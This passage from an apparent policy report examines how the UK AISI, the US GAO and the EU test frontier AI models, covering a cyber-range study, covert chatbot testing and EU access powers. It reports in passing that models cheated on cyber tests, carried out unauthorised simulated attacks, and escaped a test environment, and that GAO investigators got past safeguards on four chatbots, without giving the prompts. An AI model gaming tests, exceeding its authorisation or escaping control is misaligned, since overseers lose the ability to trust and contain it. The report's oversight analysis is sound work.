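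The study's most important limitation came from an error in a router's setup, which let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems directly. AISI had meant them to break into the outer machines first. It described the actual starting point as "assumed compromise", a term for tests that begin after an attacker has gained a foothold. The study therefore shows how far these models can get once they are inside a well-defended network. Several headlines gave the impression that the models could also break in from outside, which the study does not show.

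Other conditions probably limited the models' performance. AISI gave them no internet access, which has been its default since the July accident, so they could not look for tools or information online. It said a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the results, and told readers to treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Both Astra models now score 100 per cent, so the range can distinguish them only by speed and cost, and AISI will need a harder range to measure their successors. It plans a new version with stronger isolation and two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

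### Grounds for relying on AISI

When AISI gets access to a model, that access is still good by the standards of outside testers. It had GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, as it asks of developers, but only for four days, well under the European benchmark of 20 working days. The institute could not make up for its lack of access to Mythos 5.1 by working harder on other models.

The December study is mixed evidence of AISI's skill. Few bodies could have built such a range, and the experiments the models ran to get through it suggest it was demanding. But AISI made an error with the router and badly underestimated how quickly models would improve. The forecast is the less serious failing, because many specialists have underestimated AI progress. The router error is more serious because an institute can control its test setups, and a faulty setup had also contributed to the July accident.

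The study is more open than the institute's early reports. It reports that AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards off, and it gives the test dates, whereas the joint reports of 2024 did not give the length of access. AISI has been less forthcoming with Parliament. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond properly to a request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

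The tests affected decisions, at least inside government. On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC urged British organisations to reassess their defences. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He advised organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also cautioned that the result did not prove AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation, and acknowledged that none of his practical advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

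There is no sign that the tests changed OpenAI's plans for GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale days after they ended. AISI's conclusion supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached "Critical", the level of cyber capability at which OpenAI's safety rules are strictest. OpenAI had made that judgement public at the launch, so the study does not show whether AISI would contradict a developer.

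### Dependence on American consent

To test an American model, AISI needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the US government's. British lawmakers had warned in July that the country's AI strategy relied on continued access to models under American control, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026). The same month, delegates from several national institutes met in Seoul, unsettled by the export controls on Mythos. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that they asked for earlier information from Washington before it took similar steps. ONCD's request two months later suggests that the appeal had little effect.

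AISI's publications are its best defence against any charge that it will avoid offending those who give it access. On 21 July it reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability tests. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report and with its access to OpenAI's next models in doubt, it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. On 23 October, when it had strong reason to want access to Anthropic's newest models again, it examined why Mythos 5 had misbehaved.

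OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6.2 Astra six weeks after the September finding, so the institute did not lose its next test by publishing bad news. This is strong evidence that AISI does not simply protect developers, though it is less conclusive than it looks because outsiders cannot see what AISI chose to leave out. The evidence also concerns the companies more than the governments. AISI's blog has no post criticising ONCD's request, and the parts of de Zoete's letter quoted in news reports stated the lack of access to Mythos 5.1 without blaming anyone. A civil servant who reports to the Cabinet Office could hardly have done otherwise while ministers were negotiating.

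AISI's willingness to publish unwelcome results will not help if it has no models to test, which may happen. A British law on testing would be only a partial solution, since a developer might then have to choose between obeying the British government and pleasing the American one. The government is also trying to build up a domestic industry, and in June it told the House of Lords that it was investing £1.6 billion in British AI firms and hardware. That might give Britain more influence in the long run, but it will not give AISI access to American models.

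For now Britain's best protection is that the United States also benefits from the arrangement. In July AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, several weeks after American officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments. OpenAI has fixed faults that AISI found. American officials would lose some of this help if they shut AISI out, but they evidently accepted that risk in September. If they shut AISI out again, it could still test models that anyone can download. In July it estimated that two recent models of this kind were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, so its warnings would come about half a year late.

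## August to December 2026: testing that needs no consent

A government whose testers lose early access to a model can still test the version on sale, as any customer could, or pass a law requiring the developer to cooperate. In the second half of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of covert tests on four commercial products, and the European Union began enforcing a law with compulsory powers. Neither approach has yet given a government what AISI and CAISI get from a willing developer.

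### Covert tests of four chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO to find out how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, identifies these as the four most-used platforms as of April. After consulting experts, the investigators chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and spent less than 12 hours on each platform. They checked the answers through their own research, site visits and interviews with experts.

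The prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, and the investigators got past them every time. GAO concluded that each platform produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. It withheld the prompts and did not disclose which platform gave which answers. The plans contained errors, including inaccurate maps and a date that matched no scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. GAO did not assess whether a real attack would have succeeded.

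Anthropic objected that the platforms had faced different scenarios, so they couldn't be compared, and that GAO had no baseline showing what the same investigators could have done without AI, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO accepted the first objection. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO also agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and had captured only one moment in time.

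The missing baseline is the more serious problem. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* quotes GAO as writing that the details were "not novel" and that many were available online. GAO thought the danger lay partly in speed, because AI had completed in hours plans that could have taken weeks or months. But it did not measure that difference, and told Anthropic that doing so was outside the scope of its work. The study is good evidence that the safeguards on four popular products failed against determined users, but weak evidence of how much those products would help an attacker.

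OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added. It also reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, a result that GAO's report does not independently verify. Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also said their products had improved since the spring. SpaceXAI added that GAO had used paid American accounts, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones, though an attacker can also buy a subscription.

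One advantage of covert tests is that they can show how a company responds to a suspicious stranger. Tests that an institute arranges with a developer reveal little about this, because the developer knows who is asking the questions. In GAO's covert tests, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors.

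### What a customer's account cannot reach

GAO could test only models already on sale. Its report came out about half a year after the tests, so the companies could fairly reply that customers were using newer models by then. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before launch and published the results within three weeks. Covert testers could work faster than GAO did, but they would still start after launch, when harm could already have begun.

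A customer also has to test a model with its safeguards on. GAO's investigators got past the refusals, but they could not tell whether they had seen the worst each model could do.

Some models are not available to ordinary customers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations, so a British official could not have tested it by opening an account. Developers tend to restrict the models that worry governments most, so covert testing is a poor substitute for testing those models with the developer's consent. The account suspension also suggests that a company can end a covert test without knowing it was one, if it notices suspicious requests early enough.

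Covert testing may still encourage cooperation. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail after seeing the findings, so that it could reproduce the results and possibly strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. A developer that expects covert tests has some reason to let a government institute test its models first, because it can then fix faults before they become public. The incentive is modest, though, because GAO made no recommendations and did not name the platform behind each result, so no single company was much embarrassed.

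### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest legal powers over frontier models in either Europe or the United States. These powers belong mainly to its AI Office, which could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers must also notify the Commission of their most powerful models and keep those models safe and secure. The rules identify these models by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

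The Commission can first demand documents and information. If these don't show whether the company is complying, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a large-scale risk, the office can evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may then request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send queries to the model, or by other means, including source code. The request must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

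The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, defines access much more broadly. Access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity, which AISI can only request.

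The regulation also allows the Commission to appoint outside experts. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR, which has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Few evaluators are qualified, so a strict reading would leave the Commission with few experts to choose from.

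A company that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the AI Office can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*.

### The first requests, and the gap before release

The Commission sent its first binding requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. In one, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies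 get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests for information from the Commission, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In October, news reports said the Commission was investigating the two companies over the July break-ins. "Investigating" overstates what had happened publicly, since a request for information comes before formal proceedings. The Commission is not publicly known to have compelled any developer to hand over a model.

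The Commission may also be unable to test a model before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts legal fights over this broad reading, because some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. Even if the official is right, the Commission could act only after a model had escaped, so it would gain no right to test one beforehand.

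The July regulation only partly fills this gap. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but only if it has preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Such evidence would be hard to get about a model that the Act may not yet cover. A developer can also choose not to sell a model in Europe, which probably puts American-only releases such as Mythos 5.1 outside the Commission's reach.

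Europe's powers are therefore strongest after launch, when AISI and CAISI need them least. Such powers would still have helped in some earlier disputes. For example, Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Under a law like Europe's, a regulator could then have demanded the weights or ordered Google to withdraw the model.

### Audits and pledges in the United States

No federal law requires an American developer to let the government test a model, and the framework under the June order is voluntary. States have begun to legislate instead. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Developers now release several models a year, so a company could launch a model and replace it between two audits. The audit requirement also does not by itself give a government institute access to an unreleased model. But an auditor could find out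 whether a company follows its own safety rules, which no one can establish from GAO's tests or a week with a finished model.

The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers some of the same subjects but has no legal force. The external audits that the companies have promised could start long before those in Illinois. But a company that breaks its promise faces no fine, and the auditor has no law to rely on if the company withholds information.

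The administration's Super Intelligence Force may recommend something firmer in its report, due around 1 February 2027. In a CNBC interview on 12 October, its vice chair, Scott Kupor, suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to check and enforce compliance, MeriTalk reported. He thought existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility could provide part of the legal basis. Those laws usually apply after harm has occurred, so they would give a developer a reason to test carefully but would not give the government a right to observe the testing.

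| Measure | What it requires or allows | Who is subject to it | Pre-release access for government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's covert tests | Nothing from the developer | Makers of products on sale | No |
| EU information requests | Documents and answers | Companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market | No |
| EU evaluations | Access to the model, possibly including its weights | The same companies | Doubtful |
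| Illinois audits, from 2028 | An independent audit every year | Large developers | Not by themselves |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments, including an external auditor | Six companies that signed | No guarantee |

### Proposals for a statutory institute

Legislators in both countries have proposed bills to establish CAISI or AISI in law. Such a law could make an institute permanent, so that a minister could not abolish it. It could also protect the institute's independence, for instance by fixing the director's term or requiring it to publish results, or give the institute the power to demand a model. A bill that only made the institute permanent would leave it as dependent on developers as before.

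The two institutes need different protections. CAISI already has agreements with the main developers, so it most urgently needs independence from the White House. AISI publishes freely but had no right of access to Mythos 5.1. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a law, though a British law would not stop Washington from pressuring developers.

The next push in the United States will probably come from Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new Congress. She has promised early hearings on AI safety and is considering a requirement for more rigorous testing. Some companies support legislation. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules, and Anthropic had already asked for a transparent law in June. Both had recently faced restrictions on their releases through informal requests or export controls. Under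 a law, they would at least have known the rules in advance. A national rule could also spare them from meeting different requirements in each state.

### Would a duty help or harm cooperation?

The main economic argument for a duty is that it removes the penalty for cooperating alone. Suppose two rival developers each decide whether to submit a model for a long test. A test is worth 3 points to a company, because it finds faults and earns goodwill, and costs 1 point in delay. If only one company submits its model, its rival launches first and takes 4 points' worth of customers from it. The numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

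| | B submits its model | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A submits its model** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| **A does not** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Companies A and B are each 2 points better off skipping the test, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and get nothing, although each would get 2 points if both took it. A fine of more than 2 points for skipping would make taking the test the better choice for both.

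The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of annual turnover, is about 11 days' revenue. Paying it once would be cheaper than a 30-day delay if the delay cost a company more than about 37 per cent of its revenue for those 30 days. Few delays would cost that much, because a company can usually keep selling its older models. The Commission can also take a model off the market, which is a much bigger threat than the fine.

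The record does not entirely fit the example. OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with the American institute almost two years before several of their rivals, and the agreements evidently did not ruin them. But many outside tests have been short, often a week or less, and there is little sign that they delayed a launch. Companies may have tolerated testing because it took so little time. If so, a duty to accept testing would matter most for the longer tests that evaluators say they need.

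The objection to compulsory testing is that a company will do only the minimum. The best voluntary work, such as that of OpenAI and Anthropic with the two institutes in 2025, went well beyond access to a model. A statute can require access, but it can't easily require an engineer to mention a weakness that nobody has asked about. The threat of a fine makes such openness less likely, because a company's lawyers will want to review anything that a regulator could use as evidence. The Commission's rules forbid technical or other constraints that materially impede an evaluation, but evaluators can't object to a constraint they haven't noticed.

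This objection compares a duty with voluntary cooperation at its best, but under voluntary cooperation some models have arrived after launch or not at all. A duty that secured only a finished model and two weeks to test it would have been better for AISI than what it got with Claude 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1, though it would have added little to the work of 2025. Companies could still offer more than the law demands, and those that want early warning of their own faults would still have a reason to do so.

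The early evidence from Europe is thin. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, before the Commission's powers took effect, OpenAI offered it access to a cyber model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic had made no such offer for Mythos after four or five meetings. By early September, a month after enforcement began, Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies also told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public. They did this just before the Commission gained the power to fine them.

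The timing suggests that a company becomes more forthcoming when a regulator is about to gain power over it, but does not prove it. Anthropic also had to settle foreign access to Mythos 5 with the American government, and both companies had reasons to warn officials before the incidents reached the news. The EU also offers a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty to companies that sign and follow its voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to do. A developer in the EU can choose how to cooperate, but it can no longer refuse everything without consequences.

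Compulsory access in the United States would also give more power to whoever receives the results, and CAISI's officials now probably report to the White House. A company in Anthropic's position would have to hand its most sensitive findings to an administration that had designated it a supply-chain risk. Unless Congress first limited who could see the results and how officials could use them, a legal duty might make developers more guarded than they are now.
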